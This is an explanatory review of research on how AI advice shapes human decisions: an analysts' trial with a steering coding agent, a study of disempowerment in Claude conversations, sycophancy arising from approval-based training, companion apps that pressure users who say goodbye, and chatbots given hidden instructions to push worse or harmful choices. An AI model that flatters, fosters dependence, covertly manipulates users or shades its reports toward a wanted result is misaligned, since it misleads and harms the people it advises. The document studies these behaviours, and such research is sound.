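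The analysts' estimates depended on the four earlier decisions, so it would be wrong to conclude that the analysts kept control of what mattered. From the coin flips for those decisions alone, the researchers could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or close, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common recommendation. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, so a repeat of the trial might well produce a lower figure. But it shows how an analyst could reject the agent's advice at the end and still recommend what the earlier coin flips had made likely. A manager who reviews only the final recommendation would miss the influence of those earlier decisions.

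### Whether the analysts noticed

When the researchers asked participants after the task to justify their choices, 77% gave at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None of the participants suspected that somebody had assigned the agent's views, and those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

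The agent set out its arguments in plain text, the analysts read them, and they remembered most of their decisions accurately. Classic subconscious manipulation therefore does not describe the result well, although 新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind as calling it that. Some of the commentary also treats the result as proof of mind control, which fits poorly for the same reason.

The 15% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems that participants overlooked the agent's role. People justifying a decision normally give their reasons without saying who suggested them. An accountant who explains why she spread a cost over five years would not usually add that a colleague had proposed it. Participants who left out the agent may therefore have known perfectly well that it made the suggestion. The 52% who claimed the recommendation as their own were not clearly wrong either, since the agent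 had only a weak direct influence on that decision. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

The analysts could not see how they would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. People are bad at judging this even without AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, whereas most of the agents denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. Professionals who have good reasons available for any choice can easily mistake those reasons for what caused it.

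The data scientist Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Many journals and employers ask this question. An analyst could honestly report that she used an agent for the coding, and her readers would not know that it had also decided what to measure.

### Faster work with fewer serious errors

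The same trial contains good evidence that the agent helped. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

Only 11 people worked without AI, so the 55% presumably means six people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 83%. Even the bottom of that range is above the 6% in the AI group, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A more serious problem is that, according to 新智元, the 11 had chosen to work without AI. If so, differences in skill or motivation could explain some of the gap. A real benefit still seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

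Iqbal's study suggests that the benefit also depends on how people use an agent. Participants who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. All 20 had the same agent, so the study cannot show how they would have done alone. Weaker analysts may also have delegated more, which could explain the invalid solutions.

Taking the agent away might protect the analysts' independence, but on the trial's figures, many of them would then make mistakes in the code. Such an analyst would serve a board poorly, even if she had chosen every option herself. It would be more useful to keep the agent's help with the code and reduce its influence on the judgement calls, which the two results suggest are separate matters.

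### Whether accepting a defensible option is a loss

It is unclear what the analysts lost, since the agent never favoured an unreasonable option. A diner who cannot choose between two good dishes and takes the waiter's suggestion loses no autonomy worth having. In many of the decisions, the analyst had no opinion before the agent advised her, and she might have chosen just as arbitrarily without it. If she later learned about the coin, she might well reply that equal weights were a sound choice and that she would make it again. She would then appear to pass the endorsement test.

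The trial gives reason to doubt that reply. Because the coin was random, the analysts who ended up with equal weights were on average just like those who ended up weighting by production. Most would have been equally satisfied with the opposite choice if the agent had argued for it. Christman asks whether a person would have resisted the process had she paid attention to it. Plenty of analysts would probably object to hearing only one side of a choice that could reverse the result, even if they had no objection to the side they heard.

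A competent statistician could justify any of the "defensible" options, but they may not serve the client equally well. Equal weights treat a smallholder's gain as just as important as a large landowner's, while weighting by production puts the total harvest first. Choosing between them means deciding what the cooperative is for. The analyst should probably have taken that decision to the board, but she could do so only if she noticed she was making one.

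So the analyst's loss seems small in most cases, and the board's is larger. It hired her partly for her independent judgement, but on several points it got an effectively random choice supported by good arguments. KIberblick reports the researchers' conclusion that a signature on a recommendation is becoming weaker evidence that a person has judged the matter independently.

The trial did not compare the agent with a human adviser, so it cannot show that AI is especially persuasive in this setting. A human colleague who spoke first and argued for one side would also have influenced the analysts, perhaps as much. But the same AI agent could advise every analyst in an industry, which no single colleague could do.

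### Many analysts with one model

The trial used coin flips to decide which option the agent would favour, so its influence was spread evenly over both. An ordinary agent isn't assigned a side at random, and when the researchers ran this one without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

Suppose 100 teams analyse the cooperative's data, and each makes four decisions with two options each, which gives 16 possible combinations. If every team chose at random, about six would share any given combination. If they all used one agent with the same preferences, and followed it in 86% of decisions as the participants did, about 55 would choose the agent's combination (0.86⁴ ≈ 0.55). A reader who saw 55 teams agree would naturally think the result was reliable, although most of the agreement came from the agent.

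This calculation is rough because it treats the four decisions as independent and assumes that an agent without instructions would have as much influence as one told to argue for a side, which may overstate its influence. Real analysts also do not choose at random. They share textbooks, teachers and fashions, so some false agreement existed long before AI. But textbook conventions are public and other researchers can dispute them, whereas an agent's default may go unnoticed until somebody runs the agent many times and counts its choices.

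IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of a "false consensus" of this kind, and of damage to the independence of AI safety reviews. If staff use a model to design its own evaluation, for instance, the model's preferences could determine what they measure without anyone intending it.

Uniform defaults can also help by making it harder for an analyst to search for the result she wants. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told two coding agents, working alone on a social science question, to look for the defensible analysis that best fitted a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and both changes were within the range of chance. However, the first agent sometimes stretched its written verdict to suit the hypothesis. A board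 that worries about biased consultants might find an agent's adherence to its defaults reassuring, as long as somebody has checked those defaults.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Paying people to be accurate is the remedy with the most direct evidence. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, it raised accuracy among people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points but left most of the gap in place. Shaw and Nave's combination of payment and feedback did not remove the harm from wrong advice either. Neither approach is easy to apply to judgement calls, which have no right answer to reward. Marcoccia and colleagues also suggest future research on teaching people how and when language models fail.

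For judgement calls, Herdağdelen and colleagues propose changes to the agent and to how people work with it. An agent could give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Analysts could state their assumptions aloud, and software could mark where a decision is needed. Organisations could work out which decisions require independent judgement and set aside time for them. The trial tested none of these changes, because every agent in it argued for one side.

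The study offers indirect evidence on asking for the user's view first. Among participants who had already taken a side, the agent's lean still shifted the outcome by 53 points, compared with 72 points across all analytical decisions. If people who state a view when prompted behave like those who did so unprompted, asking first would weaken the agent's influence but leave most of it. The effect may be even smaller, because people who volunteer an opinion probably hold it more firmly. Presenting both sides looks more promising, since it directly addresses what the researchers believe gave the agent its influence. But it would take longer to read, and a tired analyst might just ask which option the agent prefers.

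Users can try some of these ideas without a new product. KIberblick recommends that they write down their own inclination before typing a prompt, ask for the best case against the agent's suggestion, and record which alternatives they have checked themselves. Turner suggests adding a standing instruction that makes the agent point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. He also wants to know how the conclusions would change under the alternatives, which takes much less work with an agent than it used to. For the cooperative, an agent could run all 16 combinations and show the board how many clear the 3% to 4% threshold, so that the board itself could decide whether small farms should count as much as large ones.

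Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want developers and employers to take on more of this work. They observe that guidelines tell users to "audit" and "double-check" what an agent produces, but the software gives them almost no way to do so. They argue that developers should treat the needs of the people who oversee an agent as at least as important as what the agent can do. Theirs is a position paper, but researchers could test its proposals by adapting the analysts' trial. They could keep the coin flips, randomly give half of the participants an agent that presents both sides, and see how far the 72 points fall.

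## Chatbots consulted on personal decisions

People also ask chatbots about personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner or how to answer an angry message from a sister. The right choice depends partly on what the user values, so advice that would suit most people may still be wrong for that user. A friend of many years might notice this, but a chatbot often has only the user's account of the situation.

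Sharma and colleagues carried out the first large study of how such conversations can disempower users, under a definition that excludes most loss of skills. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and this gave them access to data that outsiders lack.

### Three kinds of distortion

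A summary of the study by Anthropic gives the example of a user who is having relationship problems and asks whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude agrees without question, the user's picture of the relationship may become less accurate. This is belief distortion, which the paper calls reality distortion. If Claude tells the user to put self-protection before communication, it may displace values the user really holds, which is value judgement distortion. If Claude drafts a confrontational message and the user sends it as written, they may have done something they would not otherwise have done, which is action distortion.

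A transcript rarely shows what a user values or what happened after the conversation ended, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these distortions. They compare it to seeing a doctor. Doctors control access to medicines and shape how patients understand their health, so every consultation has some potential to disempower, however good the doctor is. The researchers counted harm as "actualised" only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user who expressed regret or had acted on a false belief.

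The figures for potential therefore do not measure how many people were harmed. They would include someone who asks Claude to settle a series of family matters and is still glad of the advice a year later. Sharma and colleagues accept that such deference can be harmless.

They also looked for four amplifying factors, which do no harm in themselves but might make it more likely:

- vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or bereavement (severe in about 1 in 300 conversations)
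- attachment, such as treating Claude as a romantic partner (1 in 1,200)
- reliance and dependency, such as feeling unable to get through the day without Claude (1 in 2,500)
- authority projection, in which users place Claude's judgement above their own and may even call it "Master" (1 in 3,900)

The more severe a factor was, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential, and the more often that potential led to signs of actual harm. Authority projection and attachment had the strongest links with actual harm. These are only correlations, and a person in crisis has more reason to ask for drastic advice.

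### How reliable the ratings are

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little relevance, such as routine coding, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for every distortion and amplifying factor. Ratings for belief distortion ranged from mild for letting a mistaken statistic pass to severe for confirming a delusion. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group.

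To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, 350 ratings in all. Opus matched these exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is respectable for such a subjective judgement, but it is weak evidence that the rarest ratings are accurate. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations as severe for belief distortion. If it gave that rating wrongly to one in 190 of the conversations it read, half of those severe cases would be false alarms. A check of 50 conversations, which the researchers chose to include plenty of severe ones, could not detect such a rare error.

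There were also errors in the other direction. In a separate test, the first filter removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues say their estimates are not precise, and it seems best to read them as orders of magnitude.

### How common the problem is

Severe cases were rare, while mild ones were fairly common. The table gives approximate rates.

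| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion was the most common kind at the moderate level and the rarest at the severe level. A moderate rating meant the user had handed over some significant decisions, and a severe rating meant they had handed over many decisions in different parts of their life.

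The rate of severe belief distortion was 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases. This assumes that its users and answers resemble Claude's. The figure also counts conversations rather than people, so a few very heavy users could account for many of them.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so an average over all uses greatly understates the risk for someone who mainly asks about their marriage.

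Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. The cause is unclear. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Alternatively, as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users may have submitted complaints about them, so personal conversations became a larger share of the sample.

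### Messages that people sent and regretted

The clearest cases of actual harm involve messages users sent to other people. In the most extreme conversations about romance, Claude wrote one ready-to-send message after another, sometimes for more than 100 exchanges. It supplied the emojis and told users how many hours to wait before replying. Users sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next one.

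In about 50 conversations that the software grouped together, people had sent family members, former partners or people they were attracted to messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through. Many regretted it immediately. The summary illustrates their regret with the quotations "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are not users' exact words. Some recipients blocked the sender or broke off contact.

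Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual action distortion in 0.018% of all conversations. The true figure is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot. However, people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study does not report how often. Users who complained that a message did not sound like them provide stronger evidence than those who only regretted sending it. Their complaint is about whose message it was, so by their own account they fail the endorsement test.

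Signs of actual belief distortion were more common, at 0.048%. Users came to believe that people were conspiring against them or that someone they loved had hidden feelings, and some ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most of them kept these beliefs and might well have told a researcher that they endorsed their actions, but their endorsement would have rested on a false belief that Claude had helped to create.

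Claude did not usually push people towards any of this. They asked it what to do, or whether they were in the wrong, and it told them. When users' beliefs became distorted, it was most often because Claude had agreed with what they already suspected, often about what someone else was thinking. Claude rarely invented claims outright. This resembles docility, except that people were often accepting their own opinions, repeated by a source they took to be independent.

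### Why training on approval can reward agreement

Developers call this kind of agreement sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It stems partly from how companies train chatbots. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The company uses their choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly.

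Suppose many users ask a chatbot whether they were right to walk out of a family dinner. It could tell them they were, or ask how their mother might describe the evening. If, say, 60% of the people comparing these answers prefer the first, the preference model learns to score it higher, and the chatbot learns to give similar answers. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants the chatbot to flatter users. The process has the same weakness as a feed that learns from clicks, because people judge the advice before they know how it turned out.

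Sharma and colleagues tested whether users approve of the riskier conversations by looking at the thumbs up and thumbs down that Claude's users can give. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the average, for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was well below average where users had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regret, but it stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief and acted on it.

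These ratings apply to whole conversations, and the people who give them are not typical users. The ratings also do not show that people like being disempowered, since a user may simply appreciate a clear answer. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful one.

The researchers also directly tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and let the preference model pick the best answer from groups of different sizes. A preference model that always avoided disempowering answers would pick one only when every answer in the group was disempowering, so it would pick fewer of them from larger groups. For example, if half of the answers were disempowering, it would pick one from a group of four 1 time in 16.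 The real preference model picked disempowering answers about as often whatever the size of the group.

It did not share the bias in users' ratings, but it did not correct the problem either. The model that judged which answers were disempowering was also inconsistent. It sometimes cleared an answer just because the answer ended with a phrase such as "but you know best", even though the advice was identical.

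Giving users' ratings more weight in training can make a chatbot more flattering. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become far too flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and that changes in the update had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

Rewarding chatbots for users' approval could encourage them to foster dependence as well as to flatter. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to show that an adviser rewarded for approval gains by encouraging reliance once the relationship is long enough.

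### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Experiments can show what users would have done with a less agreeable chatbot, which conversation records cannot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how agreeable 11 leading models were. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

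In one experiment, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to endorse what the person had done or to disapprove of it. People given the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale than those given the disapproving one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute.

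Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with a critical one, so their results do not show which of the two changed people's minds. The agreeable chatbot may have made people stubborn, or the critical one may have made them contrite. The researchers had considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral answers as approval. A critical chatbot can also be wrong, since it too has heard only one side.

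Participants liked and trusted the agreeable chatbot more, and their stated likelihood of returning to it with similar questions was 13% higher. Some described it as "objective" or "honest". The paper's title calls this dependence, but wanting to use a chatbot again is much weaker than doing worse without it, which the study did not test. The finding helps explain why companies have little commercial reason to make their models less agreeable.

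In one of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the reply and others that a person had. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but a reply that agreed with them affected their judgement just as much, so knowing that an adviser is a machine does little to protect people against flattery.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Every other day, participants discussed personal matters with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while another group had no chatbot. After the three weeks, those with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They spent no less time with other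 people.

That is a small difference, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. Their explanation is that the agreeable chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, so friends and family compared less well. People in this group were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to someone close to them. But they did not feel more certain of their views than people who used the neutral chatbot, and they did not come to see themselves as better than the average person. Over three weeks, the agreeable chatbot seems to have affected how people felt about others more than how they saw themselves.

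Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice. People seem to know the difference between being understood and being well advised, and many care more about being understood. That is reasonable in a conversation, but it becomes risky if the person then acts on what the chatbot said.

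### What happens when people follow the advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested how often people follow a chatbot's personal advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

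In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice, although they had only been chatting about their interests. People may take up casual suggestions easily, or they may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Either way, the comparison makes the 75% less striking. More surprisingly, 62% of those who described their problem as very severe still reported following the advice.

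Following the chatbot's advice did participants little measurable good. Their well-being fell for a time after the conversations about problems, and in the longer run they were no better or worse off than people who had talked about hobbies. A second model checked every reply and blocked harmful ones, and the researchers later judged that 0.09% of replies had potentially contained harmful advice. The trial therefore shows that people act on a decent adviser's suggestions, but not that they gave up their own judgement, since a person who goes for a walk the chatbot suggested may have thought it was a good idea.

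Personalisation had a modest effect. When GPT-4o had access to a participant's personal details and questionnaire answers, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. Participants given the personalised version also reported higher well-being at follow-up than those given the standard one.

In a later Google DeepMind trial, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. With all three, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and found it more competent and useful. Personalisation made no clear difference to any of this. At first, people were less willing to take advice from the personalised versions,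 possibly because it felt intrusive for an unfamiliar chatbot to have so much information about them.

After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. Comfort with asking other people had fallen among participants whose chatbot used earlier conversations and those whose chatbot had no information about them, but not among those whose chatbot used their questionnaire answers. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that using questionnaire answers makes a chatbot feel more like a machine, and so harder to mistake for a friend. This explanation is a guess, and with so many outcomes in one study, a few differences between groups will arise by chance.

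The trial also measured perceived self-efficacy, or people's confidence in their general ability to cope. By the end, this did not differ between people with a personalised chatbot and people with the ordinary one. But every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one changes that confidence. For the same reason, it cannot show whether chatbot use caused the growing closeness and the falling comfort with human advice, which might partly result from answering questions about relationships for five days.

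The two trials had somewhat different results on personalisation, probably because participants in one reported weeks later what they had done, while those in the other reported on the day how willing they felt. Neither result suggests that personalisation greatly changes a chatbot's influence. How often people return and how readily the chatbot agrees with them seem to matter more.

### Companion apps and loneliness

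Some apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, mainly offer company, with advice secondary. Users talk to a character that remembers them and acts as a friend or partner. These apps have a stronger commercial reason than an ordinary chatbot to prolong conversations, and some push users to stay when they try to end one.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues collected 1,200 farewells from six popular companion apps for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). In roughly four out of ten, the app responded with an emotional tactic, such as saying that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something it had been about to reveal, or writing as though it were holding the user by the arm. In experiments with American adults, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as neutral replies did.

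People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. This is unusually direct evidence that a system can work against a decision its user has just announced. The factor of 14 makes the effect sound larger than it is, because people who get a polite goodbye send hardly any further messages. The tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers later. One of the six apps, which promoted well-being, did not use them. Companies can therefore avoid these replies, and they are hardly a side effect if a company knows about them and keeps them.

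The same apps help some people. In separate experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which companion apps supported isolated people and eased suicidal thoughts among students who had no one else to talk to. They argue that a blanket ban on warm or intimate conversation would take this support away from people who need it and drive some of them to less supervised systems.

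It is less certain whether the relief lasts. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed to help with both loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users.

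People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, though, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. The effect could also run both ways, if someone turns to the chatbot because she is lonely and then has less reason to ring anyone.

Xu and colleagues argue that a user may be entirely satisfied after gradually handing over her judgement, so "surface consent" is not evidence of autonomy. That goes too far if it means ignoring what she says. A widower who talks to a companion app every evening, knows what it is, and prefers it to the television is deciding for himself how to spend his time. His satisfaction is weaker evidence of autonomy if the app has been discouraging him from leaving, or if he has stopped seeing friends without noticing. It would be worth asking him again after a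 fortnight without the app, which might also show whether he depends on it or just likes it.

### Rules in California and China

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is an AI. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must tell them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

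The law does not prohibit fostering emotional dependence. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped operators from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, but legislators removed that part.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, addressed dependence more directly in draft rules on humanlike AI published in December 2025. The draft would bar providers from aiming to replace users' social contacts or induce dependence. Providers would have to watch for signs of excessive reliance and intervene, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companion services would also have to let users leave easily, which would rule out the attempts to prolong conversations that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when users said goodbye. However, a provider can detect dependence only by closely monitoring users'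 emotions, and it could use the same information to keep them talking.

The evidence casts some doubt on the simpler measures. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery worked just as well on people who believed an AI had written it, so a label will probably not protect anyone from bad advice about a quarrel. Reminders about time may help someone who has talked all evening, but they would not help a user who spends ten minutes on a message to her ex-husband and then sends it. A ban on chatbots obstructing users who try to say goodbye looks better founded, because it targets a specific practice with a measured effect and still lets people stay if they want to.

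### What developers have changed

In August 2025, OpenAI began showing break reminders during long ChatGPT sessions. It also said that if someone asks whether to leave a partner, ChatGPT should help them think the question through rather than decide for them. That October, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped allowing people under 18 to have open-ended conversations with its characters.

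Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models but has not disappeared. Cheng and colleagues' study included GPT-4o and other models of its age, so today's chatbots may well take the user's side less than 51% of the time. But Anthropic also says that reducing sycophancy will not be enough, because many users ask for a verdict or a script, and even a perfectly honest model would give them one. The company's safeguards work mainly on single exchanges, so they can miss a user who has asked a reasonable question every hour for a month.

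Sharma and colleagues suggest that an assistant could check in with users from time to time, as friends do. They also think an assistant that remembered a user's values might distort them less. For instance, it could point out that the cutting message she has asked for conflicts with what she said last week about wanting to stay close to her brother. Such personalisation would support her autonomy, provided the record of her values is accurate and she can correct it. None of the trials has tested such an assistant.

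They would also like preference models to learn from users' long-term outcomes. A company could, for example, ask people a month later whether they were still glad they had sent the message, and give that answer more weight than the thumbs up they gave on the day. This would probably identify many of the messages people regret. It would help less when a chatbot has confirmed someone's false belief, since most such people in the study expressed continued belief rather than regret.

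## Chatbots with a hidden aim to persuade

When a chatbot flatters people, it is usually a side effect of its training. But whoever writes its instructions can also give it an aim that is hidden from its users. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) use the episode in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* to illustrate the wider fear that a company doing this more subtly might change what millions of people believe without their noticing.

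### When influence counts as manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator deliberately and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, such as a bias, a low mood or misplaced trust. Rational persuasion differs because it offers reasons that the person can examine and reject. Coercion leaves the victim no acceptable alternative, but the victim knows it. The paper treats manipulation as a threat to autonomy because manipulated people think they are making up their own minds.

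The philosopher Michael Klenk objects to the hidden-influence account because manipulation is only sometimes hidden. A man who sulks until his wife cancels a trip may be manipulating her in plain view. The objection seems right about families, but a chatbot with secret instructions fits the hidden-influence account well. Google DeepMind (2026) instead defines harmful manipulation as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. A chatbot that secretly frightened people into taking up jogging would be manipulative under the hidden-influence account, but it would not meet DeepMind's definition of harmful manipulation. The hidden-influence account is more useful for thinking about autonomy, because people can lose control of a decision that turns out well.

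A chatbot with a hidden aim can mislead a user even when everything it says is true. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to choose between two fitness trackers. One costs $100. The other costs $60 plus $6 a month for a required subscription, or $204 over two years. The chatbot has instructions to sell the second, so it tells her, truthfully, that the second is cheaper to buy, lighter and popular with runners, but doesn't mention the subscription.

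She also draws a conclusion from what the chatbot leaves out. Suppose half of all such products have a serious catch, and an adviser on her side would mention it nine times out of ten. If that adviser mentions no catch, the chance that there is one falls from 50% to about 9% (0.05/0.55). With an adviser that never mentions catches, the chance stays at 50%. Her reasoning is sound in both cases, but she can't apply it correctly without knowing whose side the adviser is on.

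### Advisers instructed to promote a worse choice

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested advisers of this kind on 233 people. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in September 2026 under a new title. Each participant read three scenarios, either about purchases (a fitness tracker, weight-loss medication, an online clothes shop) or about emotional problems (low self-esteem, a fight with a close friend, criticism at work). Each scenario came with a ready-made question and four options, one of which the researchers designed to be the best. The worse purchases were a product that did not exist, one over budget and one with recurring fees. The worse ways of coping were avoidance, venting without reflection and self-blame.

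Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with an adviser based on GPT-4o, and rated them again. About a third of the participants had a neutral adviser. The others had an adviser with a hidden scoring rule that gave it 100 points for leading the user to a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and nothing for the best. Half of these advisers also had a list of psychological tactics.

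The researchers report the main result as an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If, for example, 20% of people preferred the bad option after talking to a neutral adviser, the odds would be 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. An odds ratio of 6 would raise the odds to 1.5, which corresponds to a chance of 1.5/2.5, or 60%, triple the original 20%. If the chance started at 2%, the same odds ratio would raise it only to about 11%.

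The table gives the odds of rating the hidden target above the best option, relative to the neutral adviser. It also gives the share of participants who called their adviser helpful, which Nonalgorithmic reports from the published version.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, odds ratio | 1 | 5.24 | 7.96 |
| Emotional problems, odds ratio | 1 | 5.52 | 5.71 |
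| Purchases, called it helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional problems, called it helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |

Nonalgorithmic puts the shift towards the worse option at up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. Some people's preferences also shifted for the worse with the neutral adviser, either because ratings drift or because even a supposedly neutral model can steer people towards worse choices. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility.

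The tactics made no reliable difference, so a short instruction about what to promote was enough. Some participants mentioned unprompted that the adviser might have ulterior motives, but they seemed less likely to notice in the emotional scenarios, where people found the adviser with a hidden aim about as helpful as the neutral one. Each of the six groups had only about 39 people, so a few people could shift these percentages noticeably. A bigger limitation is that nobody was spending their own money or mending their own friendship, and people may be easier to persuade about an imaginary tracker with no brand name.

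An experiment with doctors suggests that expertise offers little protection against a chatbot with a hidden aim. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 doctors who practised neurocritical care, from 42 countries, work through anonymised cases from that field. Every doctor used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one steering them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. Harmful decisions rose from 2% under the first set to 49% under the second, and correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Of the 190 doctors who made at least one harmful decision under the second set, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model, and only two doctors suspected systematic steering.

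The comparison is between a sabotaging assistant and a good one, so if the good assistant improved doctors' decisions, it overstates the damage relative to doctors working alone. Doctors treating real patients might also check more. Even so, a rate of 49% among specialists is far too high to explain by unfamiliar subject matter.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

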